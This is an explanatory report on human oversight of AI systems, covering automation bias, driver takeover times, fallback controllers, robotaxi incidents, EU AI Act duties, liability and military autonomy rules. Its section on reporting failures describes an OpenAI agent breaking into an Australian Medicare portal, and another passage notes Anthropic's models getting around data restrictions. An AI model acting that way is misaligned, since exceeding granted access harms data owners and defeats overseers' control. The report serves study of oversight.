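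Showing uncertainty has the best trial result so far. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which part of the display helped, and the traffic light works only if the other models don't share ChatGPT's mistake. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's own confidence.

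*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes that organisations plant known errors in the cases people review and measure how many the reviewers catch. Neely reports no trial of this. With 50 planted errors, a hospital could estimate its reviewers' catch rate to within about 14 percentage points, enough to tell 60% from 30%. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, as the recruiters with the imperfect tool were, but that is speculation. The hospital would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient. It would also have to include errors on unfamiliar cases, or the estimated catch rate would be too high.

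The World Economic Forum recommends that people regularly practise without the system, as pilots fly without autopilot, but this recommendation also lacks a measured effect. The Polish clinics are a discouraging example, because their doctors did almost half of their procedures without AI after it was introduced and their detection rate still fell. If the problem is attention more than skill, practice alone may not solve it.

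### Where people add value

People are most useful when they have information the system lacks or can check its output against their own evidence. In the breast-screening experiment, the checkers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits, which are usually easy to recognise, but only 21% of those over benign masses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The checkers were also better at correcting errors when they knew whether a person or the AI had made the first reading. After allowing for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had made that reading, so these radiologists did not treat the AI as an authority.

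Dividing the work can help too. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when each handled separate parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues stress that the analysis doesn't establish causes. A hospital could have radiologists read all children's scans themselves and use the tool only for adults' scans.

The most encouraging result comes from patients who are unusual for the AI. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones brittle. At least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76, including 52 in which the AI had missed a fracture. A single radiologist would probably do less well, because these were cases on which several experts agreed. The radiologists also agreed with one another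 more often when they used the tool, which is reassuring when the tool is right but makes their agreement a weaker check when it is wrong.

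## Intervening in time and falling back safely

Someone who notices an AI system's mistake still has to do something about it before it causes harm. This takes several steps, and together they must fit into the time available:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The time to act lasts until the action takes effect, so for a car it includes the braking. The time until harm is measured from when the danger arises, whether or not anyone has received an alert.

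If a driver needs five seconds to take over a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) on a motorway, the car covers 150 metres in that time. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 75 metres, so the driver has to start responding at least 225 metres before an obstacle. A five-second delay hardly matters to a radiologist, who takes minutes to read a scan and whose serious delays come from the queue of scans waiting to be read. It is too long for a naval crew with two or three seconds to stop an incoming missile.

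### How long drivers take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10%. Some of the simulator results they collected show how much the situation matters:

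| Drivers and situation | Average takeover time | Standard deviation | Distance at 30 m/s, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no other task, light traffic, urgent | 2.58 s | 0.97 s | 77 m |
| Young, no other task, heavy traffic, urgent | 3.52 s | 1.17 s | 106 m |
| Young, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 3.61 s | 1.79 s | 108 m |
| Older, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 4.33 s | 1.84 s | 130 m |

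A few drivers take much longer than the rest, so the averages understate the problem. If the older readers' times follow a log-normal distribution, a common skewed shape, one in twenty of these drivers would need about 7.8 seconds or more, and the car travels 234 metres in 7.8 seconds.

A 2019 meta-analysis cited by Liang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reports that only one case exceeded 8.7 seconds. But each case is itself a group average, which hides the slowest drivers. Individual drivers in situations without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Times in real cars were shorter, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds for four manufacturers, though the drivers and situations also differed from those in the simulators.

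Drivers need time to complete a takeover after they first touch the controls. The studies in the review recommend warning drivers 5 to 15 seconds ahead. Liang and colleagues calculate that, on average, drivers took 2.65 seconds of the recommended warning to respond and had 6 seconds left to deal with the situation. If the warning is longer, a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm. A ten-second warning at 30 metres per second also requires the car to detect a situation it cannot handle from 300 metres away, and some failures come with no warning.

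Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 364 drivers of cars with driver-assistance systems on real roads, where drivers often take over without a request. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the time left before impact at current speeds) fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. The danger therefore often peaks after the person has taken control. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the system had switched off. This doesn't mean the drivers made things worse, since many probably took over because the gap was shrinking.

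### A simple controller behind the learned one

When no person can react fast enough, a second machine can intervene. In the Simplex design, a learned controller normally runs the system, and a decision module can switch to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified is safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the module can switch back once the system is safe and stable. The simple controller doesn't have to do the whole job. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, it performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll and a pull, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

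The module has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent the harm. One way to do this is to calculate every state the system could reach before the next check, and to leave the learned controller in charge only if

$$\text{Reach}(x, \Delta t) \subseteq S$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $\Delta t$ is the time until the next check, and $S$ is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. Suppose a car's simple controller just brakes, and the module checks ten times a second. At a steady 30 metres per second, the module must switch at least 78 metres before a stationary obstacle, because the car travels 3 metres before the next check and needs 75 metres to brake. A driver who takes five seconds to start braking needs 225 metres.

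Like an off switch, a simple controller that can overrule the learned one works even if nobody knows why the learned one is failing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller may be far more capable but doesn't have the final say.

The key challenge, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), is drawing the line between safe and unsafe states. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note that the learned controller's freedom depends on how large a region engineers can certify for the simple one. If the region is small, the simple controller takes over often and the learned one adds little. In *The Black-Box Simplex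 Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, which allows more powerful backups. In one case study, neural network controllers provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

Such proofs hold only if the module has accurate information about where the obstacles are. In a self-driving car, that information usually comes from a learned network, so the safety check will miss any pedestrian the network fails to detect. The design is also of little use when the output is a judgement, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, because nobody has a simple verified rule for making it.

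### When the fallback is the danger

A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop, preferably at the side of the road. The industry calls this stopped state a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk can be high. He reconstructs a crash from reports commissioned by Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary whose robotaxi was involved.

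On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human driver hit her and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it struck her. Braking at that moment would have avoided the collision, but the robotaxi commanded braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the robotaxi stopped with her underneath it 1.78 seconds after the impact.

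The software had classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over. It began to move again a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. The car stopped for good at 8.8 seconds because the software had detected a slipping wheel, though it never detected that someone was trapped. Without that stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

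The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure. Pulling over makes sense after a minor sideswipe but is dangerous with a person under the car, and whether the car moved depended on the perception system that had just lost track of her. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff. He suggests that Cruise may have preferred a quick pull-over because people had criticised it when its cars blocked traffic.

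Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the software and says that an update would have kept the car stationary in this crash. The company estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles, so even a large test programme could easily have missed it. By contrast, Waymo says in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from a person.

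Staying put can be dangerous too. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lanes of ring roads (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Police said nobody was injured, but some passengers were reluctant to get out because of the heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. No single fallback is safe everywhere, so designers have to work out when each one would be the wrong choice and whether the system could detect this.

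### Limits and approval in advance

People can also gain time by restricting a system before it runs. If the car in the motorway example travels at half the speed, the driver needs 94 metres instead of 225. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California regulators banned the company's robotaxis from freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. But a slower or narrower system is also less useful, as Liu and Xu note. Restricting a system to one area also doesn't protect against unusual events there, such as a power cut.

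For software agents, the equivalent is a limit on permissions, such as blocking an agent from deleting patient records. The limit applies however fast the agent works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends restricting what can happen without further authorisation, so that reviewers can concentrate on the decisions with the greatest potential impact. Permission limits fail if the agent finds a way around them, as Anthropic's models did with restrictions on data.

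The other option is to have a person approve an action while there is still time to think. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends using human attention when a robot is about to make irreversible contact or is in a state it has not been trained on. For a weapon, the equivalent is approval before launch. But an approval depends on facts that can change. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a lorry, and the weapon takes 20 minutes to arrive. If a bus parks beside the lorry after ten minutes, her decision no longer protects bystanders unless she learns about the bus and can call the weapon off.

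Approval also takes people's time. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews get worse when requests are too frequent or rushed. A company that requires approval for every small step may therefore get less careful decisions about the few steps that matter.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Operators of driverless fleets save money by having each remote worker help many cars. The workload depends on the number of cars $N$, how often each one needs help $\lambda$, and how long the help takes $s$:

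$$a = N \lambda s$$

The result, $a$, is the number of workers that would be needed if calls arrived with no gaps or overlaps. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) reports that Cruise's cars in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles on average. Suppose a car averages 12 mph, calls every four miles and needs 30 seconds of help each time. It then makes three calls an hour, so 40 such cars would keep one worker busy all the time.

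In practice, 40 cars are too many for one worker, because calls arrive at random and some overlap. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models this with $k$ workers and counts a call as lost if all of them are busy. The standard formula for the share of lost calls is

$$B = \frac{a^k / k!}{\sum_{j=0}^{k} a^j / j!}$$

With one worker and 20 cars, $a$ is 0.5 and a third of calls come when the worker is busy. With ten workers and 200 cars, the ratio is the same, but only 1.8% of calls come when everyone is busy. Large fleets can therefore manage with few staff per car on an ordinary day. According to Waymo's letter, about 70 remote assistants are on duty for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to say how often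 people intervene, so outsiders cannot check whether that staffing is enough.

The formula assumes that calls are independent, but a single event can affect a whole fleet at once. If a blackout makes each of the 200 cars call six times as often, $a$ rises from 5 to 30 and all ten workers are busy for 68% of calls. The company would need 40 workers to keep that share below 1.8%.

This happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a backlog of requests delayed responses and added to congestion. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 1,593 stops of more than two minutes among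 829 cars. Ordinary traffic caused some of these stops, and 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. But emergency dispatchers had to call Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A disabled robotaxi held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

Each car can also need more time when many stop together. Stanford CIS notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car as a separate request is poorly suited to doing this.

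Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of calls, but it also removes a human check in an unusual situation. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Even a suspension takes time to work. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., and the city received the most reports of problems between 6 and 8 p.m.

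## Legal duties of oversight and proof that it works

European law will soon require a hospital that uses an AI head-scan tool to appoint and train someone, such as a radiologist, to oversee it, and that person must be able to switch it off. The law won't require the hospital to measure how many of the tool's mistakes the radiologist catches, so a hospital can comply without ever finding out.

The EU's AI Act places duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and the courts, while Annex I covers AI in products already subject to product-safety law, such as medical devices. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the duties for Annex III uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for Annex I products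 now begin on 2 August 2028.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 binds the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and supply it in a way that enables them to do five things. For the radiologist and the head-scan tool, these would be:

| Ability | What an inspector could check | What would remain an assumption |
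|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | The instructions state its accuracy and known limits | She knows when a limit affects the scan in front of her |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The training material covers it | She resists it |
| Interpret the output correctly | The display explains what an alert means | She doesn't treat a missing alert as a healthy scan |
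| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The software accepts a diagnosis that contradicts the tool | She overrides it when it is wrong and rarely when it is right |
| Intervene or stop the tool | The off switch works and leaves the scans in a safe order | She notices the problem in time to use it |

The Act requires providers to describe their oversight measures in the technical documentation. But it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it doesn't require anyone to test overseers on wrong outputs.

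How well an overseer understands the tool's limits depends on what the provider knows. If a network has learned to detect neck braces instead of bleeds and nobody has noticed, the provider's instructions will not mention it.

The Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, not that they can resist it. In the Pakistani ChatGPT trial, even trained physicians did worse after receiving wrong advice. Bauer cites another experiment, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

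Providers may try to meet the duty on interpretation by adding explanations to the output. Adelard, the safety consultancy that advised the UK's nuclear regulator, warns that an explanation helps only if it is correct and the operator can understand it. In its view, current "explainable" AI does not meet this standard.

The power to override is a more concrete requirement. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, according to Bauer, a high-risk system still counts as high-risk when its human reviewer has no power to overturn the output. An inspector can test whether the override works, just as they can test the off switch. The Act also requires that the system be left in a safe state when it is stopped, which is harder to achieve with a moving car than with a list of scans.

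### What the hospital has to do

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A hospital would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. If it had reason to think the tool presented a risk, it would have to suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

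A hospital can document most of this with a staff list and training certificates. Bauer calls such procedures a poor proxy for the ability to override, and argues that a regulator can verify that ability no better than a customer can. The second claim seems too pessimistic, because a regulator could require a hospital to plant known errors and report how many its radiologists catch. Logs alone would not be enough, because they might show that a radiologist overrides the tool in 2% of cases, but not whether those were the cases in which it was wrong.

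A certificate is also not enough to ensure that overseers have the training and authority they need. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers practise on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and that overriding it not harm their careers when they work under speed targets. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, argues that companies penalise the people who use the override that the law requires. She also cites a report that OpenAI, which relies on hundreds of contractors to grade its models' answers, had fired several of them for using AI to do the work.

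Customers could try to get proof through contracts. A company with skilled reviewers can promise to pay whenever a mistake gets past them, while a company with careless reviewers would lose money on the same promise. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calculates that the payment $L$ has to satisfy

$$L \geq \frac{v}{\theta}$$

where $v$ is the customer's loss and $\theta$ is the chance of proving that the failure occurred. If customers can prove only half of the failures, the company has to promise twice the loss. Courts that limit such payments to the actual loss would not enforce this. Bauer puts American law in that group and thinks English law might be more permissive, but knows of no court that has yet accepted the argument.

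### When an oversight rule makes things worse

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* quotes his main finding, that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". Green argues that an oversight rule can therefore do harm. For example, a benefits agency might want to use an algorithm that is too inaccurate to decide claims by itself. Without an oversight rule, the agency might have to do without the algorithm, but the rule lets it adopt the algorithm if an official reviews each decision. If the official can't spot the errors, the review makes the algorithm look legitimate without protecting claimants any better.

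Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The evidence on automation bias supports Green's premise, but not the conclusion that an imperfect check is worthless. In the breast-screening experiment, checking still reduced the number of wrong readings. Some of the evidence Green wants is also available only after a system is in use. A hospital cannot measure how well its radiologists catch the tool's errors on grainy scans until the new scanner has produced such scans. If a regulator insisted on complete proof beforehand, patients might go without a useful tool.

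A compromise would be to keep the human check from the first day but not count it as a safeguard until the hospital has measured its effect. Until then, the regulator would approve the head-scan tool only if its risks were acceptable with nobody catching its mistakes. This would remove the incentive to add a reviewer for show.

Measuring the effect of oversight requires counting both the errors reviewers catch and the correct outputs they overturn. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, checking stopped being worthwhile when reviewers overturned about 1.5% of the tool's correct outputs. Suppose a hospital measures this rate at 1%. With 1,000 correct outputs, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate could still be above 1.5%. With 4,000, the margin is about 0.3 points, which would place the rate below the threshold if the hospital also knew the catch rate precisely.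 A large hospital could manage a study of this size, though someone would have to establish the right answer in every case.

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) goes further than Green and argues against human oversight of decision-support systems. He says people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the AI's advice just when it would help most. He proposes that they commit in advance to following the AI. That could work where an AI system has a long record of doing better than people on familiar cases. It is dangerous with unfamiliar inputs, where nobody has established that the system does better and it may give wrong answers with high confidence.

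### Who takes the blame

When oversight fails, people often blame the person closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense. Adelard uses a similar term, "liability sink", for a person an organisation puts in the loop to absorb responsibility.

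In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online Digest, Htin cites an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and its safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver neglected the job, but Htin points out that people tend to disengage when they passively monitor a mostly reliable system. A company that assigns such a job can foresee this.

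Htin proposes to spread the responsibility through the law of negligence. Courts often use the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that satisfies

$$B < P \times L$$

$B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose a warning about untested scanners costs a hospital $20,000 a year and would prevent one missed bleed every ten years, each causing a loss of $1 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, more than the warning costs, so omitting the warning would be negligent.

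The formula is hard to apply to overseers. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns that doctors can't see, no amount of effort lets a doctor verify its output. Htin therefore wants courts to replace the vague burden of "watching carefully" with specific duties:

- The deployer has to design the work around what people can do. This includes showing when a system is outside its training data and training staff on its failures.
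- The developer has to demonstrate technical robustness. If the system causes harm that nobody can explain, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk-management standard.
- Both have to monitor the system after release, fix known faults and report failures.

These duties would help an operator who had no real chance of preventing the harm. But a developer could rebut the presumption with documents showing that it had followed a process, so the proposal shares some of Article 26's weakness. Some of Htin's recommended measures also lack good evidence. For example, Htin favours making people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, but the physicians who did this in the heart-sound study got no benefit.

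EU law already shifts part of the burden of proof. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult for the victim to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law.

### How a penalty can distort decisions

Holding overseers liable can also change which patients benefit from AI. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) modelled this mathematically in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, prompted by a 2024 American rule against discrimination through clinical algorithms. In the model, a doctor chooses between two treatments and can consult an AI tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. She pays a penalty if she follows a wrong recommendation for someone in that group.

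A simplified version, without the payments for using AI or its running costs, shows the effect. Let $q$ be the doctor's chance of being right by herself and $\rho$ the tool's chance of being right. The right treatment is worth $b$, and the penalty is $\ell$. For a patient in the disadvantaged group, she uses the tool only if

$$\rho b - (1-\rho)\,\ell > q b \quad\Rightarrow\quad q < \rho - (1-\rho)\frac{\ell}{b}$$

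Suppose the tool is 90% accurate for most patients and 85% accurate for the disadvantaged group, and the penalty, which is meant to protect that group, equals the value of the right treatment. The doctor consults the tool for most patients whenever she is less than 90% sure, but for the disadvantaged group only when she is less than 70% sure. If she is 75% sure about a patient in that group, she decides alone, and the patient's chance of getting the right treatment is 75% instead of 85%.

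The effect can reverse as the penalty grows. When doctors stop using the tool, its maker has a reason to improve its accuracy for the disadvantaged group. Above a certain penalty, the maker switches to a tool that is equally accurate for both groups, which removes the doctor's liability. A moderate penalty can therefore be worse than a small or a large one. Luan and colleagues also find that a law requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups, because the maker may lower accuracy considerably for one group while raising it only slightly for the other.

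The model has not been tested on real doctors, and it assumes that they know how accurate the tool is for each group, which is unlikely when inputs are unfamiliar. Other models also suggest that liability must be set carefully. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. By that standard, penalising a radiologist who has no time to check the scans would not be desirable. Mao, Huang and Shen (2026), in *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI*, find that better AI does not always justify lighter liability for doctors.

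### Safety cases

Liability usually applies after someone has suffered harm, but an organisation can be required to produce a safety case beforehand. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators already have to produce safety cases showing that risks are "as low as is reasonably practicable". Adelard's report examines how they could make this case for systems that contain AI.

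The British nuclear industry expects two kinds of support for any computer-based system: evidence that its developers worked to a high standard, and independent checks of the result. Both are weaker for AI. Good development practice doesn't reliably remove errors from learned behaviour, and independent testers can try only a small part of the possible inputs. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software. The argument therefore has to rest largely on the people and equipment around it, and Adelard describes three claims an operator could make:

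- A failure of the AI would not cause a hazard. For example, the AI adjusts a valve, but a physical stop keeps every possible setting safe.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but something else prevents it, such as an automatic shutdown or a human supervisor.
- The AI adds some risk but removes a greater one, as when a robot enters a radioactive area in place of a person.

To justify using AI, the operator has to show that it does better than the alternatives. Showing that every output is safe isn't enough, since a random number generator could also control a valve within safe limits.

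A claim that relies on a human supervisor needs evidence that the supervisor can recognise when to intervene and can bring the system to a safe state. Adelard divides this work into steps, such as detecting a problem, reporting it to someone who can act, finding the cause and containing the harm. An operator could test each step separately. Detection is often the hardest to prove, because a wrong answer may look plausible. Adelard also advises against relying heavily on monitors for unfamiliar inputs.

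Some claims about oversight are much easier to prove than others. A hospital would struggle to show that its radiologists notice most of the head-scan tool's mistakes. It could instead claim that a radiologist reads every scan within 30 minutes, whatever the tool reports, and use timestamps to check this. If the claim is true, a missed alert could delay the reading by no more than 30 minutes.

A safety case can still be wrong, especially if the people writing it already believe the system is safe. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI tool with a good record could encourage the same assumption. A safety case also becomes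 outdated when the developer retrains the network, because an update can introduce errors anywhere, so the tests have to be repeated.

Britain's nuclear regulator is nevertheless fairly optimistic. ONR (2026) reports that a trial project with industry found more uses of AI that could proceed safely under the existing rules than companies had first proposed.

### Reporting failures

Organisations can correct their safety cases only if they hear about failures. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company told the government almost three months later.

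Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

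OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell the agency, and the news took nine more to reach the top of government. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the prime minister said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

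A legal deadline could have shortened the 29 days. The AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and less time for a death. But that duty mainly covers serious harm to people, property or critical infrastructure, so it might not have applied to a similar breach in Europe. Htin proposes that deployers also report near misses to a central database. Once the database listed a type of failure, other companies could no longer call it unforeseeable and would have a duty to guard against it.

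Government agencies also need a staffed contact point for urgent reports, so that warnings don't wait in a public inbox. Neither measure would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach, because OpenAI couldn't report a breach it hadn't noticed. To find it sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor the agent while it was running.

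## Military systems

A military can use AI in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets once someone has activated them, or in decision support for the people who choose the targets. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radars by itself, is arguably an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for command and control, provides decision support.

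Diplomats have argued mostly about autonomous weapons, but the errors that made news in 2026 involved decision-support systems. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses, so the rules are mainly national, apart from the law of war, which requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets out the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. Its central rule is that their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, since a commander's decision about when and where to launch can be enough.

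The word "appropriate" in the directive is deliberately vague. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it a flexible term, because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The directive also defines weapons that attack without further human intervention and sets out how to approve them. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore inaccurate in maintaining that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which can at most describe current practice. According to Just Security, there is no known report that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon of this kind, but also no known official denial.

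The directive's main safeguard is a review in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Realistic tests must give confidence that the weapon works against enemies who adapt, and that it completes an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask an operator. A substantial change in the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings, or in the enemy's expected countermeasures, requires a new review. In principle, this requirement deals well with distribution shift, but it works only if someone notices that the surroundings have changed. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need", though a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver.

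Some weapons are exempt from senior review. One exemption covers supervised defences that fire at equipment, such as missiles or drones, during sudden or massed attacks. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Whether a weapon needs senior review can therefore depend on what counts as a specific target group.

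Just Security illustrates the difficulty with a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt for them one by one. A tank travelling at 30 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the aircraft saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The commander approved an attack on a group of vehicles in one place, but if the drones search the whole area, they determine which vehicles belonged to that group.

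An inspector cannot tell from a drone's hardware which rules apply to it. The Altius, made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself, and it would be an autonomous weapon if no operator made the final decision on each attack. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes that decision.

### The update ordered in June 2026

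On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and its directives website has the January 2023 version. The secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but the notice need not be public. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

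The order could lead to looser or stricter rules. The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that AI systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, which requires systems to generalise well. Its definition of controllability is weaker, requiring the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A weapon could meet that standard even if the correction came after its first wrong strike.

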